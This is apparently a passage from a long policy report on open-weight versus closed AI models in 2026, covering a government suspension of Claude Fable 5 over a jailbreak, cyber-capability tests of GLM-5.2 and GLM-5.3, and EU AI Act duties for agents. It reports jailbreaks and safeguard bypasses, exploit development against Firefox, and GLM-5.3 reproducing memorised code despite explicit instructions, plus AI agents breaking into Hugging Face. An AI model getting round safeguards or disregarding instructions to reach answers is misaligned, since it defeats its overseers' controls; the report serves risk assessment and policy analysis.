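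It was nearly 4 a.m. on Saturday in Paris. If the firm with the invoice agent had been using Fable 5, the agent would have stopped overnight unless its harness could switch models automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* singles out companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model. Some of these companies may have come to depend on Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it.

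#### The government's grounds

The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood from officials that they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced this to a report from researchers at Amazon. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

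Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards in this way. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a more specific concern, that a China-linked group might reach the abilities of Mythos through the jailbreak. This claim comes from anonymous sources and remains unconfirmed.

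#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied but argued that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It added that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

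Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and was losing business while the model was off. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also saw a tension in Anthropic's position, noting in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that the company had described its Mythos models as exceptionally dangerous and then dismissed the jailbreak because other models could do the same.

The two claims can both be true, since the first concerns everything the model can do and the second only what this jailbreak got out of it. But on 12 June, officials couldn't rule out that someone who had got past the classifiers once would get further, and Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. A short pause to investigate was defensible, but giving the company no written details is harder to defend.

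The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Mishcon de Reya, a federal judge found that the government's measures in that dispute appeared designed to punish Anthropic. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. These events make the stated motive for the directive harder to accept without further evidence, though they don't prove that the motive was political.

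#### How access returned

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The public had been without Fable 5 for about 18 days, roughly five times as long as it had been available. Some foreign organisations in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5.

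Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Next Web reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions requiring the company to search for and address security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

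### GLM-5.2 in the same week

Late on 13 June, a day after the directive, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 with a slogan that included "Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone". The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) described this as turning the American ban into a selling point and noted that the weights weren't yet available. Z.ai published them on 16 June. For the next two weeks, anyone could download GLM-5.2, while nobody outside Anthropic's control could run Fable 5.

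A similar order against GLM-5.2 would have had much less effect. The US government could have told American hosts to stop serving the model, and perhaps made Hugging Face delete it. Firms that relied on those hosts would have lost access as suddenly as Fable 5's customers did, but they could have taken the weights to a host in another country. A firm running its own copy would have had no interruption, although continuing to use it might have been illegal. Z.ai also could not have repaired those copies if Amazon's researchers had found a serious jailbreak in GLM-5.2.

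GLM-5.2 was the weaker model, well behind the leading closed models in CAISI's hacking tests. A company that had chosen Fable 5 for long, difficult programming jobs would probably have missed it, but GLM-5.2 might have been good enough for reading invoices.

### Who benefits from an off switch

The strongest everyday argument for central control is that a developer can repair a model after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that it served through ChatGPT. Outsiders then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, as Casper and colleagues describe. When it published the weights of gpt-oss later that year, it gave up the option of doing the same for those models.

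The same central control had delivered the faulty update. Someone running an open-weight model gets a new version only by choosing to install it, and can test it first or wait for others to find problems. That protects careful deployers but does little for the customers of careless ones.

Vendors also withdraw services for reasons unrelated to danger, as Google did when it ended free access through Gemini CLI. Safeguards can also leave customers without help, since a filter that refuses a legitimate job is, for that job, as bad as a shutdown. Axios reports that when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, guardrails stopped leading American models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

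A customer may have little legal protection against a shutdown. Mishcon de Reya notes that most contracts with AI providers give the provider broad rights to suspend a service to comply with regulation. The firm sees a larger problem for companies outside the United States, which can lose a tool they depend on because of a US political or legal dispute that has nothing to do with them.

How much the public gains from being able to shut down a model depends on the harm it could do if misused. If the worst realistic misuse is better spam, the ability to recall the model doesn't justify making thousands of firms dependent on one company and one government. If the model could help a small group break into hospitals or power grids, being able to stop it justifies an occasional interruption like that of June 2026. This is a reason to keep some weights private, but also to set rules about who may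 order a shutdown and what reasons they must give, because a government can use the same power against a company it dislikes.

Deployers can reduce their own exposure without waiting for such rules. The invoice firm could keep a second model ready, test it on last month's invoices and set the harness to hold payments whenever it switches models. Greenberg Traurig warns that a replacement may need its own review, for example if a deployer has promised customers to handle their data in a particular way. An open-weight model on the firm's own computer would be the hardest backup for anyone else to withdraw, but a firm of forty people would have one more system to maintain, and the model could easily be out of date when they needed it.

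## Evidence on misuse: how much risk open release adds

The ability to shut down a model protects the public only if attackers can't get something equally useful from a model that can't be shut down. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The evidence is most extensive for agents that attack computer systems, because testers can build a practice network, run an agent in it and record how far it gets.

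### A method for estimating marginal risk

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm would happen without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines.
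5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the increase.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. It applies them to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concludes that the research was not good enough to say how much risk open models added. The fourth step requires evidence of added risk, so a study that shows a model explaining something dangerous has not completed that step if a search engine would have explained it too.

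For hacking, the threat might be a moderately skilled criminal group using an agent to break into companies. The existing risk is high. Criminals can buy stolen passwords and ready-made malware, and the spies Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude Code, a closed product. Most existing defences, such as software updates and network monitoring, work the same way whatever model the attacker uses, but an attacker can escape a vendor's filters and account bans by running an open model. So the fourth step depends mainly on how good open models are at hacking and how much help attackers can already get from closed models despite safeguards.

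The added risk also depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 adds a lot of risk compared with a world without open models, but less compared with August 2026, when Kimi K3's weights had already been public for a month. A developer deciding whether to publish one model needs to compare it with what is already public, while a government considering a rule for all open models needs to compare against a world without them, because small increases in risk from many releases can add up.

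### How far open models trail closed ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It then looked for older closed models that had done equally well and measured the lag as the difference between the release dates.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight called for ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

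The other part used simulated company networks. The main network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task.

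AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. The lag has probably shortened, but the two ranges overlap and the new one is based on two models. The new range also understates V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it came out.

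A model's price may matter as much as its skill to a criminal who can keep trying after many failures. AISI estimates that a full-length run on the network costs $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs could differ.

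The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the tests did not penalize agents for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Safeguards hardly affected the results. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

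### Five months to prepare

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders with access to those models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and its weights were public by 29 August, the date of a German news report cited in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026). If GLM-5.3 is roughly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, defenders had at most 144 days after the Mythos announcement before a comparable model's weights were public.

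Some of them used the time well. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). After a vulnerability is found, someone still has to confirm it, write a fix and distribute it, and then users have to install it. Five months is plenty of time for a web browser that updates itself every week, but much less adequate for a home router, whose owner may not know that it needs updates.

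The 144-day head start also went only to the defenders whom Anthropic had admitted to the programme. For a volunteer outside it who maintained a small piece of software, GLM-5.3 may have been the first available model of this class without Fable 5's limits on hacking requests, and attackers got it the same day.

### Four tests of GLM-5.3

Four organisations published tests of GLM-5.3 between mid-September and the end of October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports CAISI's results. Fasano and colleagues tested the model at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular, a security research company. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research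 group Epoch AI tested the model on real browsers.

| Tester | What it tested | Result for GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Hacking ability | Best open-weight model to date | About four months behind leading US systems |
| Anthropic | 410 attempts to write a working attack on a software flaw | 50 succeeded (12%) | 56 for Mythos Preview (14%) |
| Anthropic | Simple ways round the safeguards | Worked 64% to 100% of the time | None worked on Claude models with safeguards |
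| Irregular | 13 multistage attacks on simulated networks | Completed 3 at least once | GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test |
| Epoch AI | Attacks on six Firefox releases | All six succeeded, at about $1,000 each | No success against Chrome |

The counts of 50 and 56 come from Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, and match AsiaOne's percentages. A difference of six in 410 could easily be chance, so the two models were about equal on this test. This result weakens the case that Anthropic could keep this ability scarce for long by restricting Mythos Preview.

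Anthropic chose the tests and would gain commercially if governments restricted open-weight competitors or if customers came to distrust them. But it gains nothing by reporting that a model anyone can download nearly equals one it considered too dangerous to sell. CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no product to sell, found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

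#### The disagreement about the lag

CAISI's estimate of four months is shorter than the six or seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index that Epoch AI compiles from several hacking benchmarks. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before either model appeared. AISI called the April models some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, so the two estimates differ on whether GLM-5.3 had made the same jump.

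The type of task probably explains part of this. Anthropic's test required one working attack at a time, and GLM-5.3 had almost caught up on it. Irregular's scenarios required it to move from machine to machine, recover from failed attempts and extract data, and it completed fewer than a quarter of them. In AISI's July study, GLM-5.2 was likewise closer to the best closed models on short tasks than on long ones. Irregular's comparison was also tougher because GPT-6 Astra is newer than Mythos Preview.

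Long attacks may not stay beyond the ability of open models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, came out only about five months after Mythos 5. Open models may still be relatively weak at hacking, as Epoch AI puts their average lag across all abilities since January 2026 at four months.

#### Safeguards and refusals

The bypass rates of 64% to 100% matter mostly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company or don't know how to retrain it. Anyone else can remove the refusals with some fine-tuning, so lower bypass rates would have slowed a skilled group only slightly. The same tricks failed on Claude, which isn't surprising, since a closed model can have separate classifiers in front of it and Anthropic knows its own classifiers better than anyone. Amazon's researchers had found a different way past Fable 5's safeguards in June.

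The other testers met even less resistance. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Ament and colleagues told the model their work was a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers, and they did not trigger any provider's safeguards, including those on Z.ai's own service.

#### Memory and real software

A model tested for hacking ability on public code may have seen the correct version of the program during training. When researchers plant a flaw in that program, the model can find it by noticing what has changed. Pogorelec reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful bug-finding runs that Irregular reviewed. Closed models also draw on memorised code. A high score may therefore overstate how well a model would find flaws in unfamiliar software.

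Memorisation can't explain Epoch AI's results in the same way, because the six Firefox releases date from 17 September to 26 October, after the weights came out. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in its source code before the corrected browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 picked out the relevant fixes and used them to attack the version people were still running, so that just visiting a web page could expose files on the visitor's computer. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest took 12.

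The $1,000 figure covers only an attack on one release after the preparation was complete. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment and early trials. A criminal would have to pay for some of that preparation, though probably only once. They spent about the same on Chrome without success, but they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome would withstand a better prompt or model.

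Of the four tests, Epoch AI's is closest to what a criminal would do, but it doesn't fully measure marginal risk because it has no comparison with an older open model or a skilled person working without AI. Ament and colleagues say such attacks used to take either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a leading closed model. If so, GLM-5.3 makes them possible for many more people.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, despite explicit instructions not to. This should concern honest users too, because they rely on agents to obey such prohibitions. A firm might, for example, tell an agent that pays invoices not to spend more than €2,000. Nobody has shown that a model that breaks the rule about code would also break a payment limit, but the firm would be wise to test this and to enforce the limit in the harness.

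### What happened after the weights were published

By 6 October, GLM-5.3 had been available to anyone for more than a month, and Blanco reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That day, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long supported open models, concluded in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden change.

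About two weeks later, there was a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people named "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and others involving GitLab, a service for storing and building software. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident at the end of the month. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the people who respond to such emergencies were under strain.

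#### What can be traced to open models

So far, there is very little evidence that open release adds to the risk of misuse. The events that Lambert lists come without evidence that an open model was involved. Their timing is suggestive because they followed the release of GLM-5.3, but they also followed months of searching for software flaws with closed models through Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak. Researchers commonly give a software developer up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they announce it, so someone probably knew about some of October's flaws before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

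A disclosure also means only that somebody found a flaw and reported it, which is what defenders are supposed to do. If AI makes flaws easier to find, disclosures will rise even if attacks don't. A better measure of harm would be the number of break-ins through flaws that had no fix at the time, compared with the same months of earlier years.

Even that would not show which model the attacker used. Vendors of closed models can search their logs for attacks, but Z.ai has no logs from other people's copies of GLM-5.3. The best-documented AI attacks will therefore tend to involve closed models, regardless of how often criminals use open ones. A quiet month after a release is some evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence against espionage, because successful intruders try not to be noticed.

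#### Lambert's reassessment

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word, and now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had warned of a period of instability.

Lambert still thought some warnings had been exaggerated. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Lambert considered the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos more reasonable, and observed that the chaos had so far been confined to people running large digital products. He also thought the Firefox attack showed how many things have to go right for a hacker, who must still build a malicious website and get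 people to visit it.

Lambert is right that a working exploit is only one part of a crime, and that those who expected GLM-5.3 to cause immediate disaster were wrong. His inference about April is weaker, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months fixing flaws with Mythos Preview. If Mythos's weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had the same ability before any of that work was done. The calm in September can't show what would have happened without that head start, and may partly be a result of it.

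Neither side said in advance how many incidents, of what size and by what date, would prove it wrong. Until somebody does, people can read the same events as either a narrowly avoided disaster or ordinary trouble. Lambert took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, but the strain could just as well mean that the system had little capacity left.

### What defenders gain from open models

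GLM-5.3's ability to find software vulnerabilities makes it dangerous, but it is also useful to people who maintain software. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to do this through practice in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5.

Z.ai says it then used the model on real software and found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), 1,097 of these were of medium to high severity. They affected operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, and some had been there for about 40 years. These discoveries didn't require open weights, because Z.ai made them with its own model before it published anything. Project Glasswing's total of more than 10,000 also came from a closed model. Open release helps afterwards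 by letting people outside such programmes search their own code without applying for access.

Organizations can also use a downloaded model to check their code for weak points without sending that code to a vendor. A bank or a hospital may be unwilling to let an outside company see those weak points. Because a downloaded model doesn't change, the bank can repeat the same check each time it updates its software and know that any difference comes from the software.

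Hugging Face is the clearest example of a defender that needed an open model. It used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because of the guardrails on American models. A person analysing an attack has to show the model the attacker's commands and ask what they do, and a filter can easily mistake this for a request to attack someone. Closed vendors could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, but that would not help an organisation that did not expect to need approval and is already under attack.

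Whether defenders can keep up depends on how fast they fix flaws as well as how many they find. The Firefox experiment exposed a weakness in the repair process, since attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, shortening the wait between publication and release, and not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome both moved to weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 needed only two days, so those changes reduce the danger without removing it.

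Proprietary software has this problem too. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixed from the compiled program alone. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do the same, and it makes no claim about whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall. Organisations that update quickly will probably benefit, while those with old equipment and no security staff will bear most of the added risk.

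### The dispute over open weights

The people who argue publicly about open weights often have a business that depends on the answer. They took their positions before GLM-5.3, so those positions can be compared with the new evidence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a company that controls its model can respond to misuse by changing the model or cutting off a user, but loses this ability once the weights are public. He was comfortable with open release of smaller models but worried about where the practice would lead as models grew. In a 2025 interview, he said open weights lack some of the usual benefits of open source because nobody can read a model the way a programmer reads code.

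The tests support Amodei's point about control. Fasano and colleagues easily got round GLM-5.3's safeguards, and Z.ai can't repair the copies that people already have. The tests also show how short a delay one company's caution can create, since a model equivalent in at least one important skill was public within five months.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei at a Paris technology conference in June 2025. Huang argued that safe AI comes from developing it in the open, where others can examine the work, rather than from a company working in private and then assuring everyone that the result is safe. This is a good argument about inspection, since GLM-5.3's availability let CAISI, Irregular and Epoch AI test it. It is a weaker argument about misuse, because finding that a model will attack a browser doesn't stop anyone from using it to do so. Nvidia sells chips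 to companies that run open models and would benefit if more companies did.

Clem Delangue leads Hugging Face, which distributes most of the models in question. Delangue testified to a US House committee in June 2023 that open development prevents AI from becoming a set of black boxes, makes companies more accountable and spreads the economic gains more widely. Much of this argument is unrelated to hacking, so a debate limited to exploit counts leaves it out. A country might accept some additional cybercrime to avoid depending on three American companies. Three years after the testimony, Hugging Face was a victim of closed agents and benefited from an open model.

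*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper led by Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes a position between them. It accepts that open release has brought large benefits and should remain normal for most models, but argues that some future models might be too dangerous to publish. For those, it recommends that developers seek the same benefits by other means, such as access for researchers, outside audits and wider participation in decisions about AI. The paper does not promote a product, and its case-by-case approach fits the evidence best. Its weakness is that these alternatives cannot always replace an open model. An audit programme, for example, would not have given Hugging Face's investigators the working model they needed that week.

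Two other writers think the focus on the most powerful models is mistaken. One of them, Saxe, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals have more to gain from a moderately capable agent that they can run in private. No single task holds most criminal groups back, but an agent that helped with many tasks, without any vendor seeing, could change how they work. If Saxe is right, the danger arrived in June with a model several months behind the leaders, and a rule covering only frontier models would not have applied to it.

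A Lawfare column goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments strengthen security, instead of imposing guardrails and export bans, to prepare for a time when everyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. Stronger security is sensible under any policy. But delaying that time can be worthwhile even if it always comes eventually, and Project Glasswing's partners have found thousands of flaws during the delay so far. The value of a delay depends on how many defenders can use it, which is a reason to widen their access to restricted models early.

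OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are near the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with Z.ai as well.

### Biology, fraud and influence operations

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, and there are good reasons for the warning.

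In biology, the safeguards look similarly weak. The Next Web reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that the model refused none. A person with the answers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to cause a disaster, whereas an agent can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. But a single biological attack could be far worse, and society can't patch people's vulnerabilities as it can with software. There are also too few biological attacks to learn from, so a long period without one would be less reassuring than a similar period in hacking. Developers can keep dangerous biology material out of the training data, an approach that works poorly for coding models.

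Fraud requires much less capability. A small model released years ago can write a convincing fake invoice, so a new frontier model adds little to any one email. Agents could add more by finding thousands of victims, adapting each message and answering replies. Models well behind the frontier can probably do this too, so the lag between open and closed models hardly matters. Banks and email providers are better placed than model developers to stop this kind of fraud.

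Influence operations depend even less on the model. The Russian and Iranian groups that OpenAI banned in October 2026 got most of their reach from a research centre with real staff and from outlets that agreed to publish their articles. If the groups had used an open model, OpenAI would not have seen their activity, but they would not have reached more readers.

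## Legal duties: who answers for an open or a closed agent

Banks and email providers may be best placed to stop invoice fraud, but a firm that has already lost money needs to know who is legally responsible. Up to five parties may have been involved in building, running or using its agent: the model's developer, someone who modified the model, the company that built the agent, the host that runs it, and the user. When the model is closed, contracts usually connect them. The user pays the builder and the builder pays the model's vendor, so each has a supplier it can ask for information or sue. Someone who downloads a model's weights normally gets only a licence, and the developer may never know they have the model. Most open licences also disclaim any warranty.

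A legislature can replace the missing contracts with statutory duties. The European Union has done this in the most detail. California has a narrower law for the largest models. The US and Chinese governments have used export controls to decide who may receive a model.

### Models, systems and the July 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as GPT or GLM, separately from AI systems, the software built around them. The Act has no category for agents, but an agent counts as an AI system because the definition covers software that works with some autonomy and can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market under their own name is its "provider", even if they give it away. A firm that uses an agent in its work is a "deployer".

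The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines, new prohibited practices and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office among the main changes. The later deadlines apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, who now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the affected uses.

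The duties of model providers remained in force, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The law firm Cobalt points out that the Act's transparency duties took effect on the same day, despite the delay for high-risk systems.

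### What the open-source exemptions cover

The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover those that are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to the transparency duties, which apply to systems that deal directly with people or generate content. Most agents write messages to somebody, so few can rely on the exemption for everything they do.

Open-source models get more relief. Every provider of a general-purpose model normally has four duties:

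- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its architecture and use, is exempt from the first two duties. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use or excludes companies with many users doesn't qualify, so an open-weight model isn't automatically exempt. Moonshot might not be exempt for Kimi K3 because it published the model under a restrictive licence.

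In the EU, a company that builds on a closed model has a right to documentation about what the model can and can't do. The second exemption removes that right for companies that build on exempt open models, though they can learn some things from the weights that no closed vendor would tell them.

None of this relief applies to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate smaller models. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

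Some of these duties are hard to apply to published weights. A developer can test a model before release whether or not it plans to publish the weights, but it can't track incidents on machines it doesn't know about. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. A closed vendor could comply within hours, as Anthropic did with a different government's order in June, whereas Z.ai could only delete its own copy. For open-weight models, the EU's effective rules are therefore those that apply before publication.

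### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who fine-tunes a model may become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

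This threshold keeps small companies from having to document a model they didn't train. But it is based on effort, and removing a model's safeguards takes very little, so a person who does this and posts the result stays far below a third. That person may break other laws, but the Act's model rules don't hold them responsible for the modified model. The original developer has little control over such changes.

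According to the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU also counts as the model's provider. A clause in a foreign licence can therefore leave a small European firm with duties it cannot fulfil.

### The Commission and agents

Much of what the Commission has endorsed about agents concerns the models inside them. Under its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which outside experts drafted, developers of systemic-risk models should consider the tools a model can use and the harness around it when they test it. This advice is sensible because a harness can add a lot to a model's abilities. It is harder to follow for published weights, because the developer has to guess which harnesses people will build later.

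The Commission has begun using its new powers on closed developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) had described such incidents in October as the first test of the rules. However, an unreleased model was behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The Act's model duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so OpenAI could argue that some of its internal work falls outside them.

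### A small firm that sells an agent built on a Chinese model

Suppose an eight-person software company in Tallinn downloads a Chinese open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 100,000 invoices. It puts the model into an open harness, runs both on rented servers and sells the agent by subscription across the EU. One customer is the forty-person firm that wants its invoices paid.

The company first has to work out whether it has become a model provider. Suppose that the original training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which makes the threshold 2 × 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per token (a piece of a word) for each parameter the model uses. If the model uses 40 billion parameters at a time and an invoice comes to 1,000 tokens, the fine-tuning takes

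6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (100,000 × 1,000) = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is about 80,000 times below the threshold. If the Chinese developer had not published its figure, the substitute threshold would apply, and the company would still be more than a thousand times below it. The Chinese developer remains the provider of the model, and the Tallinn company becomes the provider of the agent.

The model was trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. If its licence is suitable, its developer must publish a training summary and have a copyright policy, but does not have to give the Tallinn company any documentation.

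The agent isn't high-risk under the Act, since paying a company's invoices is not among the listed uses. The Tallinn company's main duty is transparency. If the agent emails someone at a supplier to query an account number, the email must make clear that an AI wrote it, unless this is already obvious. The company must also mark text that the agent generates so that other software can recognise it as AI-generated, subject to some exceptions. The vendor of a closed agent might build this marking into its service, but here the company probably has to add it.

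The table compares the Tallinn company with a competitor that sells the same agent built on a closed model.

| Task | Built on the open-weight model | Built on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Seller writes its own documentation; model developer publishes only the training summary | Seller writes its own; model vendor must also explain the model's abilities and limits |
| Test | No general testing duty for this use, but the seller is the only party that can test the fine-tuned model | No general testing duty for this use; vendor must test the model if it has systemic risk |
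| Log | No AI Act duty for this use; seller and customer should agree on logs in their contract | Same, though the vendor may also keep logs of requests |
| Disclose | Seller makes the agent identify itself and marks its text | Same, perhaps with the vendor's marking tools |
| Pay | Customer claims against the seller, which has little chance of recovering anything from the model developer | Customer claims against the seller, which may claim against the vendor within the limits of their contract |

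Both sellers owe customers almost the same legal duties. Using an open agent doesn't make those duties easier for the Tallinn company to meet, because it gets less help with the agent even though it has more control over it.

#### Who pays for the forged invoice

If the agent sends €1,800 to a fraudster, the customer's claim against the seller will depend mainly on their contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects, but only for injuries to people, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so it doesn't cover a firm's misdirected payment. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

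For the kinds of harm it covers, the directive makes the company that sells the finished product liable. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product is still liable for its defects. A hobbyist who wrote part of the harness is therefore not liable under the directive for defects in that code, but the Tallinn company is. It is less clear whether an AI company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service is acting outside a commercial activity.

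#### The same agent for job applications

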